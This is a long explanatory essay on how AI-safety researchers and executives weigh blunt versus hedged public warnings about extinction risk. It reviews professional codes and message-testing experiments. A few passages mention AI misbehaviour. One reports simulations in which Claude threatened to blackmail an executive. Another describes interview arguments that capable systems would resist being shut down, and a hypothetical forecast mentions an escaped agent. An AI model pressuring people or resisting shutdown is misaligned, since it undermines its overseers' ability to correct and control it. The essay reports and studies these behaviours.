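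Senior people can make it safer for junior people to speak. Karnofsky writes that he tries not to think less of someone for a public statement that seems wrong or badly reasoned, as long as it isn't misleading or harmful, because people learn by sharing impressions that may be badly mistaken. He does think less of people who express great confidence and turn out to be wrong. If other funders and employers judge people this way, a junior researcher risks little by stating a strange belief and her reasons, but risks more by sounding certain. She can't easily find out whether they do, and that uncertainty may keep her quiet.

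### Role

A person's role affects whether audiences take a statement as the speaker's own view or the institution's. People don't usually read a student's post as her university's policy, but they assume that a company's president knows the company's plans and can change them, so they treat his opinion as a sign of what the company will do.

Political donations show how hard it is for an executive to act only as a private person. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave money to Leading the Future, a political network involved in fights over state AI laws. According to Inc. (2026), employees questioned OpenAI's head of global affairs about the network at a meeting in May, and the company later said that Brockman had given in a personal capacity. The president of a non-profit that studies corporate political spending told the magazine that top executives' contributions can pose a serious risk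 to a company. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* states that no outside political group speaks for the company. A small donation by a junior engineer would be very unlikely to prompt a company statement.

The code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, gives leaders a heightened responsibility to uphold it (ACM, 2018). It defines a leader as anyone in a group who has influence over others, whether or not they have a title. By this definition, someone who writes a widely read blog on AI risk might be a leader, even if they have no staff and don't see themselves as speaking for anyone else.

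People's roles can also lead them to say things in private that they won't say in public. In the post MIRI published, Soares wrote that some members of Congress had praised his book privately but that none had yet been willing to endorse it. They may have been protecting their seats, or their parties and staff, and outsiders can't tell which.

### Who pays for a mistake

A statement can harm the speaker, other people, or both. The student in the opening example mainly risks her own prospects. The executive is unlikely to lose his livelihood over one sentence, but his engineers may have to defend it at work, and officials may associate it with safety researchers elsewhere.

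| Speaker | Risk to the speaker | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate student posting under her own name | High | Low |
| Chief executive of an AI company | Low | High |
| Policy adviser at a small safety non-profit | High | High |
| Retired professor with no affiliation | Low | Low, unless famous |

These ratings are rough guesses, but the distinction between risking your own job and risking your colleagues' work matters morally. People can choose to risk their own jobs for something they believe, but they can't make that choice for colleagues who may disagree with the statement or never have heard of it. Soares's call for courage is easiest to accept when the speaker will bear the consequences. The policy adviser in the table has to consider whether the next official will still agree to meet her colleagues.

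Shared risk is also a convenient excuse. Someone afraid of losing their job can say, and sincerely believe, that they are keeping quiet for the good of the field. They could ask themselves whether they would still keep quiet if they had already resigned. If not, they are mostly protecting themselves rather than the field. That may be perfectly reasonable, especially for someone with a family to support.

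### An illustrative model

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how shared risk can reverse the choice between a blunt and a hedged statement.

Suppose that the full idea, that AI could kill everyone and that its developers should stop, is worth 100 points if the audience accepts it. A blunt statement persuades 20 per cent of listeners of the full idea, which gives an expected 20 points. A hedged statement persuades 30 per cent, but only 40 per cent of the idea survives, so it gives 0.3 × 40 = 12 points. The blunt statement has a 10 per cent chance of causing a credibility cost, meaning a loss of trust in the speaker or in people linked to them. For the hedged statement the chance is 2 per cent. If L is the total loss when this happens, then

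- blunt statement: 20 − 0.10 × L
- hedged statement: 12 − 0.02 × L

Suppose a speaker who loses credibility loses 30 points, and every ally who suffers with them loses 30 as well.

| Who loses credibility | Total loss (L) | Blunt | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker alone | 30 | 17 | 11.4 |
| Speaker and two allies | 90 | 11 | 10.2 |
| Speaker and three allies | 120 | 8 | 9.6 |
| Speaker and five allies | 180 | 2 | 8.4 |

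The blunt and hedged statements are equally good when the total loss is 100 points. A lone speaker should therefore be blunt, and a speaker with five exposed allies should hedge, even though both have the same beliefs and audience. The result for the second speaker assumes that each ally loses 30 points, as much as the speaker does. If each ally lost less than 14, the total would stay below 100 and the blunt statement would still be better.

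Greater scrutiny would make a loss of credibility more likely. If it doubled both chances, to 20 and 4 per cent, the break-even loss would fall from 100 to 50. But a prominent speaker also reaches more people. If an audience ten times as large made both messages worth ten times as much, the break-even loss at the original chances would rise to 1,000, equivalent to 33 people losing 30 points each. So prominence favours hedging only if the possible damage grows faster than the audience. People who tell executives to be careful because they have large audiences often count only the possible damage and leave out the benefit of reaching more people.

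The answer is just as sensitive to how much of the idea survives hedging. If 60 per cent survived instead of 40, the hedged statement would be worth 18 points before any losses, and even the lone speaker should hedge. Soares believes almost nothing useful survives when a speaker talks about bioweapons instead of superintelligence. If nothing survived, the blunt statement would be worth more at any loss below 200, the point at which it would also be worth nothing.

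The model leaves out the harm that silence can do. It would score a speaker who says nothing at zero, but the true score could be negative, because listeners may take an expert's silence as a sign that there is nothing to worry about. The model also gives honesty no value of its own, whereas Leahy and Alfour would rule out a hedged statement that misleads the audience about the speaker's beliefs, however many points it earned. Finally, the model gives no credit for being right. With five allies, the blunt statement is 6.4 points behind, and a 10 per cent chance of gaining 64 points of credibility, for example by correctly predicting a smaller accident, would close the gap.

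### The duty to speak plainly

Some people think prominent people should speak more plainly than others. The public can't inspect an unreleased AI system or follow the technical arguments, so it relies on the people who can. Those who know the most may be the only ones able to warn everyone else, and the more people trust them, the more they mislead by holding back. Soares says people should state what they believe about AI dangers "even (and perhaps especially)" if they work in AI policy.

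A reader replying to Karnofsky's essay on public discourse argued that newcomers who write publicly mostly help themselves, because they get feedback and a reputation. Experts, in the reader's view, gain less and face greater drawbacks, but their knowledge is more useful to everyone else, so an expert who considers only their own organisation's interests will publish too little. Several other readers agreed, and one said the funder's published research had saved them months of work.

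Professional codes contain a similar duty, with limits. ACM says computing professionals are obliged to report signs of risks that might cause harm, and may need to "blow the whistle" if their leaders do nothing. It gives them a special responsibility to give objective evaluations to the public as well as to employers, and calls for "extraordinary care" over risks in machine learning systems. But it warns that misguided reports can do harm, and tells them to assess the situation carefully before reporting.

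The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers puts public safety first. Engineers whose judgement is overruled when lives are in danger must notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority. They must include all relevant information in professional reports and testimony, and avoid statements that omit a material fact. A safety researcher who testified only about terrorists while mainly fearing extinction would have trouble meeting that standard. However, the code was written for engineers, who can calculate dangers such as the load on a beam, and a legislator might reasonably ask whether a researcher's fear of extinction counts as a fact. Many AI researchers belong to neither society, so the codes are at most a model for them.

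Codes such as the World Conferences on Research Integrity's *Singapore statement* also ask researchers to limit their professional comments to their recognised expertise, which is hard to apply to warnings about a technology that doesn't exist yet. Commenters under the ControlAI post disagreed about who has expertise in superintelligence. One argued that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of modern AI, are experts in making models perform well, and that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy know more about superintelligence. Krueger, who asked in 2023 why more experts weren't weighing in, had found that AI researchers often didn't know the arguments for extinction risk. If only people with recognised expertise in superintelligence were allowed to speak about it, perhaps nobody could, and the public would hear only from people who ignored the rule.

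The public can also misread enforced silence. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 former OpenAI employees might have signed agreements not to criticise the company. The agreements barred them from revealing that they had signed, so outsiders could easily assume that the former employees had no serious criticisms.

The duty to speak and the case for caution conflict less than they seem to, because the duty is mostly about whether to state a worry and caution is mostly about how to word it. A prominent person can meet the duty by stating their main worry and still spend a week checking the wording. The two do conflict for an adviser whose colleagues would lose access to officials if she stated her main worry at all. People who believe in the duty would tell her to speak anyway, and perhaps to warn her colleagues first.

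### Rules that people propose

The simplest proposal is that people should say whom they speak for. ACM tells its members not to speak for an organisation without authorisation. When an interested party pays an engineer for a technical statement, NSPE requires the engineer to name that party and disclose any interest of their own. An AI company employee could follow the spirit of both rules by saying "these are my own views, and I own shares in the company". Saying that the views are their own protects colleagues quite well if the speaker is junior, but it does little if the speaker is the chief executive, because listeners will assume that his views and the company's are much the same.

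A commenter under Soares's post noticed that the examples Soares approved of used "I", as in "I don't think humanity should be doing it", whereas one he rejected began "we can all agree". The commenter thought that using "I" left listeners free to disagree. It also makes it harder to attribute the view to a whole field.

Before publishing, a speaker can ask colleagues to review the text. Karnofsky always gets at least one other person to read a public post, and shows drafts to the people he names unless they are outright adversaries. He tells them when he plans to publish, and that he will correct mistakes but won't write anything he doesn't believe. Clearance by an employer is different because the employer can forbid the statement. Review takes colleagues' time even when nobody has a veto. Colleagues who share the same fears may also soften every draft, so it would be sensible to ask one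 reviewer to look for places where the text understates the author's view.

Employers' rules mostly concern confidential information rather than opinions. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* lists leaks to the media among the kinds of misconduct that staff can report, alongside violations of its AI safety policies. An employee who describes an unreleased model to a reporter may be breaking such a rule. Saying that superintelligence could kill everyone reveals no secret, though the employee's manager may still dislike it. For cases that do involve secrets, the former OpenAI employees' open letter of June 2024, reproduced in Windows Central's *OpenAI staff outline key measures to address AI risks*, proposed that staff first use an anonymous process that reaches the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Where no adequate process exists, the letter proposed that they be free to go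 to the public.

Another proposal is to separate forecasts from recommendations. The Singapore statement, which came out of a 2010 international conference, asks researchers to distinguish professional comments from personal opinions. Times Higher Education's *Don't let views cloud scientific integrity* (2010) explained that researchers who recommend policies should make clear that they are going beyond their professional expertise. A safety researcher might tell a legislator, "My work suggests that we can't reliably control systems much more capable than this one. Speaking as a citizen, I'd like companies to stop building them." The legislator can then accept her forecast and reject her remedy, or ask someone else about the remedy.

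Leaving out the recommendation may not be safer, according to the commenter who thought that audiences guess experts' politics. In the commenter's example from the pandemic, a doctor who says only that outdoor gatherings carry some risk of infection is speaking to people who already suspect which protests the doctor supports. The commenter preferred a doctor who gives the medical facts and then says openly which gatherings they would allow and why.

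Speakers should also say what they have examined. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2020) discusses a complaint against a structural engineer who speculated in the press about why a roof had collapsed in a storm. According to the complaint, he was wrong, knew nothing about the roof's design and had not taken part in the investigation. In a case from the Online Ethics Center, an engineer wrote a report on a bridge for a newspaper and later told state investigators that she had meant only to identify potential problems. Newspaper readers need to see a limit like that beside the original warning. People who discuss accidents at AI companies are often in the roof engineer's position, because they know only what the company has disclosed. They can still help reporters by explaining how a test works. *Why Talk to Journalists* encourages safety workers to contribute to explanatory stories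 of this kind, among others.

NSPE requires engineers to acknowledge their errors. The ControlAI writer says that opponents will ignore an apology and keep broadcasting the mistake. That is probably true of determined opponents, but a legislator's aide who relied on a wrong figure would want to know, and will have less reason to trust the researcher next time if somebody else corrects it. A correction also works better if the original claim was definite enough to be wrong. Someone who said that AI "may pose risks" will never have to retract it, but the aide won't have learned much from it.

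## Randomised experiments on the public

Researchers could test whether a blunt warning persuades more people than a hedged one by writing both versions and randomly assigning people to read one of them. The two groups would be alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so any difference in how many were persuaded would come from the wording or from chance. The researchers could then calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

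Several teams have run randomised experiments on how the public responds to claims about AI. Those that covered extinction mostly compared claims about it with claims about other topics, such as biased decisions or job losses, so they addressed a narrower question than the one the two camps are arguing about.

### Topic and caution

Here are four sentences that the researcher in the legislator's office might choose from.

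| Topic | Hedged | Unhedged |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | "Advanced AI might pose some risk to human survival." | "Advanced AI will kill everyone if companies build it." |
| Jobs | "AI could displace some office workers." | "AI will take your constituents' jobs." |

An experiment on topic compares the two rows, and an experiment on hedging compares the two columns. Suppose readers found the unhedged sentence about jobs more alarming than the unhedged one about extinction, perhaps because they think job losses are more likely. The researcher still wouldn't know whether adding "might" to her warning about extinction would make people take it more seriously. Hedging could help with one topic and hurt with the other, so a full test would need all four sentences.

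Experiments that compare topics can measure what a speaker gains by substitution. If people respond much more strongly to job losses than to extinction, a speaker who fears extinction has something to gain by talking about jobs. But these experiments don't measure the harm that Soares predicts if listeners notice the substitution, because someone who reads about jobs in a survey has no reason to suspect that the writer is really worried about something else. To measure that harm, researchers would have to tell some participants afterwards what the speaker's main worry had been.

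### Do extinction warnings distract people from present harms?

Critics often say that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. If so, people have a reason to leave extinction out of what they say in public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

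The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They balanced each sample for gender and political ideology. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would read about different subjects in the same tone. This was a sensible way to test distraction, but it means the experiments did not test the effect of tone.

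Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely various outcomes are within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines.

| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked on this scale | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked on this scale | +0.12, could be chance |
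| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36, could be chance | +0.07, could be chance |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, could be chance |

People who read about existential risk became somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. When the researchers asked the same question on a ten-point scale in June, the rise was too small to rule out chance. Concern about immediate harms mostly stayed the same or rose a little.

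The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in May, which is what the critics would expect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments. If none of the effects were real, about three of the 69 tests would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance, so they applied a stricter standard, which the drop narrowly missed. In June they repeated the test with more people and had each person rate every statement instead of one picked at random. This time the rating rose by 0.11. The published figures imply an uncertainty range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as the one in May now looks unlikely, though a very small one is still possible.

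Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if existential harm means human extinction. Perhaps many people didn't picture extinction when they read the existential statements, or used the top of the scale for anything very bad. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) similarly found that existential risk came last when 1,063 people ranked messages about AI. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concluded that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

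A speaker who wants to mention extinction therefore has little reason to fear that readers will stop caring about bias or jobs. But the charge of distraction also applies to institutions. Unlike a reader, who can worry about both dangers, a committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between them, and a survey of individuals can't show which it would choose. The article also doesn't evaluate Soares's opposite charge that other AI problems distract officials from superintelligence.

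The researchers also did not test whether extinction warnings damage the credibility of the people who give them. Wildeford's argument about weirdness points depends on such damage. The 19 outcomes they list include support for a petition, belief in conspiracies and feelings towards AI, but not trust in whoever gave the warning. The headlines could leave a reader slightly more worried about AI and also convinced that the scientists in them were cranks, and the data would show only the increased worry.

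### Which harms people will act on

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, proposed an experiment to find which AI harms would move people to act. Its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, notes that polls show majorities concerned about AI, but few people join campaigns or put pressure on politicians. Participants would read about different harms, such as job losses, surveillance, AI warfare and existential risk. The organisation would then measure what they intended to do and whether they took a real step, such as signing a petition.

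In March 2026 Social Change Lab reported a trial with 3,467 British adults that was preregistered, meaning the researchers had committed to their analysis in advance. They randomly assigned people to read about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. An advocate of campaigning on nearer harms has summarised the results as scores out of 100. Environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest. By the end, more than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

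The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the scores are relative to the strongest topic. If so, extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that 14 per cent of readers were willing to act on it. The petition figure covers all participants, so it doesn't show which topic produced the signatures. The scores also depend on how well each text was written, so a dull page about extinction could score lower than a good page about water use even if the topics were equally moving.

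Even so, this is the best experimental evidence for substitution. It suggests that people who want a large public campaign will find it easier to build one around harms that affect people's daily lives. If the scores are proportional to the number of people who would act, an environmental message would recruit about seven people for every one recruited by a message about extinction. Whether a speaker who fears extinction should want those seven depends on whether the measures they demand would also help against superintelligence. Soares and his critics disagree about that, and the trial can't settle it.

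The trial also provides no evidence about hedging or tone. The low score for extinction has several possible explanations, so it doesn't prove that the public rejects blunt warnings. Readers may not believe in the danger, they may believe in it but see nothing they could do, or the way the text described it may have put them off. Only the last would be a reason to use milder words. If readers felt helpless, adding a clear request would make more sense.

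### What one reading session changed

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly studied whether people see AI differently when a text describes it in human terms. They worried that a finding of no effect might only mean a single reading session can't change anyone's mind, so they added a "Doomsday" group, who read strongly worded texts about the dangers of AI.

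The researchers recruited Americans through Prolific between January and May 2026 and excluded anyone who had a computer science degree or had taken a course on AI. The Doomsday readers got unedited excerpts from three published pieces. These were an overview of catastrophic AI risks by Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors, a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about AI, and Anthropic's report on simulations in which its model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive. One passage compared the power of future AI with that of nuclear weapons. Participants took a short comprehension test after each piece, and the researchers kept only those who got at least seven of nine answers right. That left 97 of the 100 Doomsday readers.

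Afterwards, these readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith that testing could make AI safe. The researchers report Bayes factors of 147,324 for the change in views on society and about 37 for the change on testing. A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as probable if people's views changed as they are if nothing changed, so these figures measure the strength of the evidence for a change, not its size. By a rough conversion from the factors and the number of readers, the average shifts were sizeable for one sitting, at a little over half a standard deviation for society and about a third for testing. The standard deviation here measures how much the shifts varied from reader to reader.

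On other questions, the evidence leaned against any change in how much readers blamed developers for harm or whether they expected AI to replace human workers. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, even though this was a main theme of what they had read. The readers clearly came away feeling worse about AI, but the data don't show whether they also accepted the argument that people might be unable to stop it, which is the part Karnofsky fears listeners lose. The sample was only 97 people, so their views may well have shifted slightly without the study detecting it.

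The design also has a weakness. The researchers assigned people to the Doomsday texts at random, but the result they report compares those readers' answers before and after reading, without comparing them with another group's. People may have guessed what the researchers expected and answered accordingly. The questions about safety testing also differed before and after, and came in the same order for everyone, so the later ones may have prompted gloomier answers. The question about society was the same both times, which makes that result more convincing. Other participants answered the same survey after reading neutral texts, so comparing the two groups would help separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of taking the survey twice.

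The Doomsday result counts against the idea that strong warnings have no effect on the public. It can't show that milder warnings would have had less effect, because nobody read a hedged version of the same three pieces, or which of the three was responsible for the effect. Hinton's warning draws on his reputation, whereas readers can judge the evidence from the blackmail simulations without knowing much about who ran them.

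### Experiments on wording, pictures and messengers

The main part of the same study comes closer to testing style. Hou and colleagues took neutral explanations of chatbots and recommendation systems and wrote two versions of each. They wrote in one version that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The 718 participants gave much the same answers whichever version they read. When the researchers pooled the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no meaningful difference on all outcomes but one, for which it was inconclusive. They concluded that the substance of a text may matter more than its style.

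Some safety advocates worry about saying that an AI "wants" something, because it sounds like science fiction. This result suggests that such wording does little to change people's views of AI, at least in the short run. However, the texts were calm explanations rather than warnings, and the researchers didn't ask whether the writer seemed sensible. People might accept an article explaining how a chatbot "thinks" and still laugh at an expert who says the chatbot wants to take over.

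Another stylistic choice, telling the story of a single victim, made more difference. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment led by Tabi Ward with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each read one short story about a danger such as facial recognition bias, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Half of the stories followed a single victim, and the others gave statistics about the same danger. Every story raised concern, but those with a victim raised it significantly more. Participants also found them more vivid, and the researchers think this explains the difference. They may be right, but they randomised whether people read about a victim or statistics, not how vivid the story was, so something else about the stories with victims could also have mattered.

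People who warn about extinction face a particular difficulty because it has no victims yet. But the most compelling story in the experiment was the only one about a hypothetical future, in which an AI-designed nerve agent harms an identifiable person. A speaker can apparently make a danger vivid before it happens. The experiment suggests that researchers who stick to figures because they think this is more careful raise less concern than they could.

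One reader of the announcement argued that making people more concerned is a reasonable goal only if they also learn something true. A story about a nerve agent may leave people frightened of terrorists, and it would then have the same drawback as the researcher's remark to the legislator about biological weapons.

Pictures seem to matter less than text. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues report an older experiment within a nationally representative American survey. Some people read a text that presented AI as social progress, and others read one that presented it as a Pandora's box. The researchers added pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing film AIs, or no picture. Support for AI was higher after the text about progress. The pictures had no effect by themselves, though they changed the effect of the texts. This is slightly reassuring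 for campaigners who worry that an editor will illustrate their articles with a killer robot, but the researchers measured support for AI, not the campaigners' reputations.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, came closest to testing whether the messenger matters, though their subject was AI's environmental impact. They divided 2,142 American adults into five groups. Four groups read a message from either a scientist or a journalist saying that AI would either help or harm the environment, and the fifth read nothing. All five then rated AI's environmental impact on a scale from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The messenger made little difference. Compared with the control group's average of 8.5, the negative message lowered the rating by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a journalist,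 while the positive message raised it by 20 or 21 points, depending on the messenger.

The messenger made a significant difference to only one of the many outcomes, people's preference for a fridge with AI features, and with so many comparisons that could easily be luck. The experiment therefore suggests that content matters far more than the speaker, but there are good reasons not to apply that to warnings about extinction. The journalist was reporting what scientists had found, so both versions relied on the authority of science. Neither messenger sold AI or was known for alarmism. People can also check a claim about electricity against measurements, but to accept a warning about extinction they have to trust somebody's judgement. They may well treat the same warning differently when it comes from Altman, Yudkowsky or a professor they have never heard of.

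On substitution, Brodeur and colleagues also found that the message about AI's energy use lowered people's expectations of what AI would do for humanity by 10.5 points and raised support for environmental regulation of AI companies by about 5 points. So a warning about one problem can make people warier of AI as a whole, and Soares may be too pessimistic when he treats other topics as a waste of attention. But being warier of AI is very different from believing that it could kill everyone, and people who want stricter rules on energy use may have no opinion about superintelligence.

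### The missing comparison

The two camps disagree about how audiences judge a speaker who gives the same warning about AI bluntly or with hedges. A search found no randomised experiments that vary the messenger, stated uncertainty or tone of an extinction warning while keeping the claim fixed, though one may exist. Researchers have tested stated uncertainty in other sciences, such as climate science, but neither camp can currently cite an experiment on AI risk that shows it is right.

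Such an experiment wouldn't be difficult to design. Everyone could read about a researcher who has spent years studying AI. One group would read her statement, "I think AI will probably kill everyone if companies keep going." Another would read, "There is a serious but uncertain risk that AI could kill everyone." A third would read only that she worries about terrorists. The researchers could split each group in three and describe her as an academic, the head of an AI company or a campaigner, which makes nine groups in all.

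They would then need to ask about more than concern.

| Question to participants | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| How much do you trust this speaker? | Credibility cost |
| How much do you trust other researchers who work on AI safety? | Spillover |
| What did she say could happen, and why? | Fidelity |
| Which laws would you support? | Effect on policy |
| Does your opinion of her change now that you know her private view? | The cost of being caught hedging or substituting |

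Researchers need about 390 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between them, by the usual statistical standard. Nine groups of that size would take about 3,500 people, almost exactly the number in the Social Change Lab trial. In its Manifund proposal, the organisation budgeted $13,175 to recruit participants for its planned British and American experiments, so the cost of participants probably isn't why nobody has run this one. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would cost more, because it would take about 1,570 people in each group, or some 14,000 altogether.

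An experiment like this would still test members of the public, who, unlike legislators, don't have to defend their opinions to a party or decide whether to invite the speaker back. The post about vivid stories notes that its participants may not represent the people who make decisions about AI safety. Results from a few thousand people on Prolific therefore can't confirm or refute what Soares says about private meetings with officials.

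These researchers all collected their answers before the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, so their results may be out of date.

### Repeated warnings

Each of these experiments measured how people reacted soon after reading something once. Hoes and Gilardi barred anyone who had taken part in one of their experiments from joining the next. That kept earlier exposure from affecting the later results, but it also means that they never measured how people respond to reading such material a second time.

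Real speakers repeat themselves, and small effects can add up. Suppose each warning reduces an audience's remaining trust in a speaker by 1 per cent. Even an experiment with thousands of participants would be unlikely to detect the drop, but a speaker who gave a warning every week for a year would keep only 59 per cent of the original trust (0.99 to the power of 52). Repetition could just as well help, if an idea that sounds absurd at first becomes familiar enough for people to discuss seriously. Leahy and Alfour expect something like this when they tell people that speaking up is what moves the Overton window. A single-session experiment could easily miss either effect.

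False alarms are even harder to study in this way, because they harm a speaker when time passes and the predicted event doesn't happen, and a 40-minute survey is too short for that. Researchers could get closer by sending people a newsletter for six months. Some readers would get forecasts with firm dates, such as a prediction that an AI company will report an escaped agent by June, and others would get the same forecasts with probabilities attached. As some forecasts came true and others didn't, the researchers could see whether a confident forecaster who is wrong loses more trust than one who hedged, and whether being right gains enough trust to make up for the loss.

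## Message ratings, rankings and before-and-after surveys

A legislator who hears from one AI researcher that AI could kill everyone may well ask another whether that's true. If the second has read the argument and thinks it silly, the legislator will probably dismiss the warning. The randomised experiments have mostly tested members of the public, so the evidence about AI researchers comes largely from weaker methods, such as asking people to rate texts or to state their beliefs before and after reading one. Campaigners have used similar methods to choose messages for the public. These studies cover audiences and events that the experiments missed, but it's harder to tell from them what effect a message had.

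### What AI researchers liked reading

Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, asked 28 researchers to work through eight introductions to AI safety. They picked people at random from those who had published papers at three leading conferences on machine learning (ML), the method behind most modern AI, in which programs learn from data. The readings took about three and a half hours in all. Participants scored each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. The table gives the combined ranking, in which some adjacent readings were nearly tied.

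| Place | Author and subject | When participants read it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, on ways of thinking about future AI | Second |
| 2 | Vael Gates, on what AI researchers think about the risks | Sixth |
| 3 | Sam Bowman, on why language researchers should engage with safety | First, with Russell |
| 4 | John Schulman, on frequent arguments about alignment | Last |
| 5 | Stuart Russell, on myths about dangerous AI | First, with Bowman |
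| 6 | Paul Christiano, on current alignment research | Fifth |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, on why alignment could be hard | Fourth |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, on existential risk from power-seeking AI | Third |

One commenter pointed out that the two lowest-ranked pieces were probably the most direct about existential risk. In written remarks, some participants complained about a focus on existential risk and on fears, which seems to support caution. But participants also disliked philosophical arguments and speculation, and they wanted empirical evidence and more from AI researchers themselves. Carlsmith is a philosopher and Steinhardt does machine learning research, so their pieces differ in much more than bluntness. To isolate the effect of bluntness, Gates and Burns would have needed blunt and mild versions of the same piece by the same author.

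Everyone read the pieces in the same order and knew who had written them. One commenter suspected that reading Carlsmith's argument first rather than last would change how people reacted to it, and might change how they rated the other pieces too. Gates helped to run the study and had also given the talk that came second, so participants may have rated it politely. With so few participants, small gaps in the scores mean little. Steinhardt averaged 5.7 for liking and Gates 5.4, and another commenter calculated that a gap at least that large would appear by chance nearly 30 per cent of the time if researchers liked the two equally.

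Liking a text is also different from being persuaded by it. A participant could enjoy Steinhardt's posts and go back to work unchanged, or hate Carlsmith's talk and keep thinking about it. The commenter who noticed how direct the two unpopular pieces were thought gentler introductions might persuade more people but convey less of the idea, leading them to work on problems that matter less for preventing extinction. Another commenter thought it was risky to assume that the arguments are correct and only the framing needs work. The researchers may have understood Carlsmith and thought he was wrong, in which case softer wording wouldn't have helped.

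### Whether researchers changed their minds

Earlier, in February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to major machine learning conferences, and put two arguments to them. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them down. Participants were fairly evenly split on both. When the team contacted them again five or six months later, 51 per cent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work.

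Half is a lot for one conversation, but the researchers judged the effect themselves and reported it to the team that had interviewed them. A "lasting effect" also doesn't have to mean more worry. Gates had no comparison group of researchers who were never interviewed, so we can't tell how many would have changed their views anyway during a few months of rapid progress in AI.

The sceptics' reasons are more useful to a speaker than the percentage. Many thought that companies would test their systems before releasing them, that designers would choose the goals properly, or that people would supervise the system and catch any problems. Some said humans have conflicting goals too and the world copes. A milder version of the argument wouldn't answer any of these objections. Somebody who thinks that testing will catch a dangerous system needs to hear why it might not. Others assumed that governments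 or AI companies already had the problem under control. For them a hedged statement could easily be worse, because it gives them no reason to doubt that assumption.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, turned the objections in 42 of these interviews into nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". He then surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in AI, who rated the statements before and after reading one of four short passages, which the survey software chose at random. The passages were Russell's piece from the earlier study, a 2000 essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy about dangerous technologies, a dramatic scenario of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a WIRED article that did not mention extinction.

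Concern rose slightly, but by too little to rule out chance, and the four passages had similar effects. The study could have missed a real effect, though, because only 87 people reached the final part, about 22 per passage. With groups that small, a study will more often than not miss a difference between two passages of less than about 0.6 standard deviations, which would be a large effect for five minutes' reading.

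Participants found Russell's piece the most convincing. It had ranked only fifth out of eight in 2022, when it was compared mostly with other pieces aimed at AI researchers, so a text's rank depends a good deal on what people compare it with. Field thinks passages backed by expertise did a little better than alarming ones, though he acknowledges the differences were not statistically significant. One participant dismissed a passage as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Others objected, again on grounds of evidence, to the way it extended a line on a graph into the future.

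Field also found that researchers who knew less about AI safety worried less. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods of supervising systems more capable than people, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. He suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. It could equally be that worried people are more likely to read about safety. His sample also included safety researchers, who know the terms and are already worried, and they probably account for part of the pattern.

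### What researchers already believe

A blunt warning sounds less strange to people who already partly believe it, and by 2022 many AI researchers were sympathetic to safety work. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* found that 69 per cent wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority, up from 49 per cent in 2016. In the same group's 2023 survey, half of those who answered put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 5 per cent or more.

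Some researchers think such surveys give people the idea. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, who read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them because many took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If other sceptics also declined, the survey overstated how worried the field was.

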